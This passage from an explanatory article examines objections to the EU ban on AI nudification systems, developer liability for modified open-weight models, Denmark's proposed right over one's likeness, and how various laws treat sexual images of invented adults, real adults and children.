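### Objections to the EU ban

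Some critics support the aim of the prohibitions but object to how they were adopted. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls them rushed in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) and argues that legislators should have used the AI Act's own process for reviewing banned practices. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland opposed adding new prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the package and make the rules less predictable. Ireland supported the addition. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, argues that victims were left for too long to seek a remedy after finding an image, and that the ban stops the abuse "at source" (quoted in Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

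That may be too optimistic about anonymous operators abroad. The ban applies to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, but an authority cannot easily fine a business whose owner it cannot find. It can still pressure the companies that connect such a business to its customers, so the Commission's questions to app stores and search engines matter. EDRi also objects that companies can still export systems banned in the EU.

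Köver reports that the organisation AlgorithmWatch warned that holding developers of open-weight models liable for every misuse by others would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies. The law limits developers' responsibility to what users can do without significant technical modification, and the corrective measures expected of them depend on how they released the model. According to Köver, someone who deliberately removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the modified system.

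It is less clear what counts as a significant modification. A low-rank adapter is quick to make or download, yet it changes how the model behaves. If adding one counts, the original developer has little responsibility for the result. If it doesn't, the developer might have to prevent adaptations that it cannot control after release.

The Regulation's recitals also justify its restriction on free expression on the grounds that the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, permits consensual images and requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose generators. If a provider errs on the side of blocking, its filters may still reject lawful requests, including requests for artistic nudes of invented people.

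### A right over one's own likeness

All these rules concern sexual images. Denmark's government proposed a broader rule in 2025. It would amend copyright law to protect people against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. Someone who found such an imitation online could demand its removal and seek compensation, even if it was not sexual, such as a fake advertisement. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for parody and satire. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but its status since then is unclear.

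With such a right, victims would not have to prove that an image is sexual or defamatory. Politicians and celebrities would also gain a new way to challenge unwelcome pictures, and how far they could use it would depend largely on how courts interpreted the exception for satire. People in many US states already have a right of publicity, but it mainly covers commercial uses such as advertising. The EU ban leaves national rights to one's image in place.

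### Invented adults, real adults and children

| Law | Invented adult | Real adult | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Not covered | Crime to publish or threaten to publish | Higher penalties for an identifiable child, and separate child abuse laws |
| Intimate image offences in England and Wales | Not covered | Crime to create, request, share or threaten to share | Separate child abuse laws, which also cover invented children |
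| EU ban | Not covered | Covers systems that make realistic intimate images without consent | Covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, including fully synthetic images |
| Danish proposal | Not covered | Would cover realistic imitations of any kind | Would cover imitations of a real child |

None of these laws protects an invented adult, because no real person has been depicted without consent. But a supposedly invented face can be recognisable as a real person, perhaps someone in the generator's training photographs. The laws could then apply, although the picture's maker may not have known whom it showed.

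Laws against sexual images of children apply regardless of consent and can cover children who don't exist. In the UK, possessing pornographic images of a child can be illegal even if they are cartoons or computer-generated, according to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). AI-generated images need not be photorealistic to be illegal, according to IWF guidance. The EU ban relies on an older directive that covers images of anyone who appears to be a child. US federal law can treat pictures of invented children as obscene, though free speech protections make this more contested than in Europe. Because an invented person has no real age, whether a sexual image is lawful can depend on how old the face looks.
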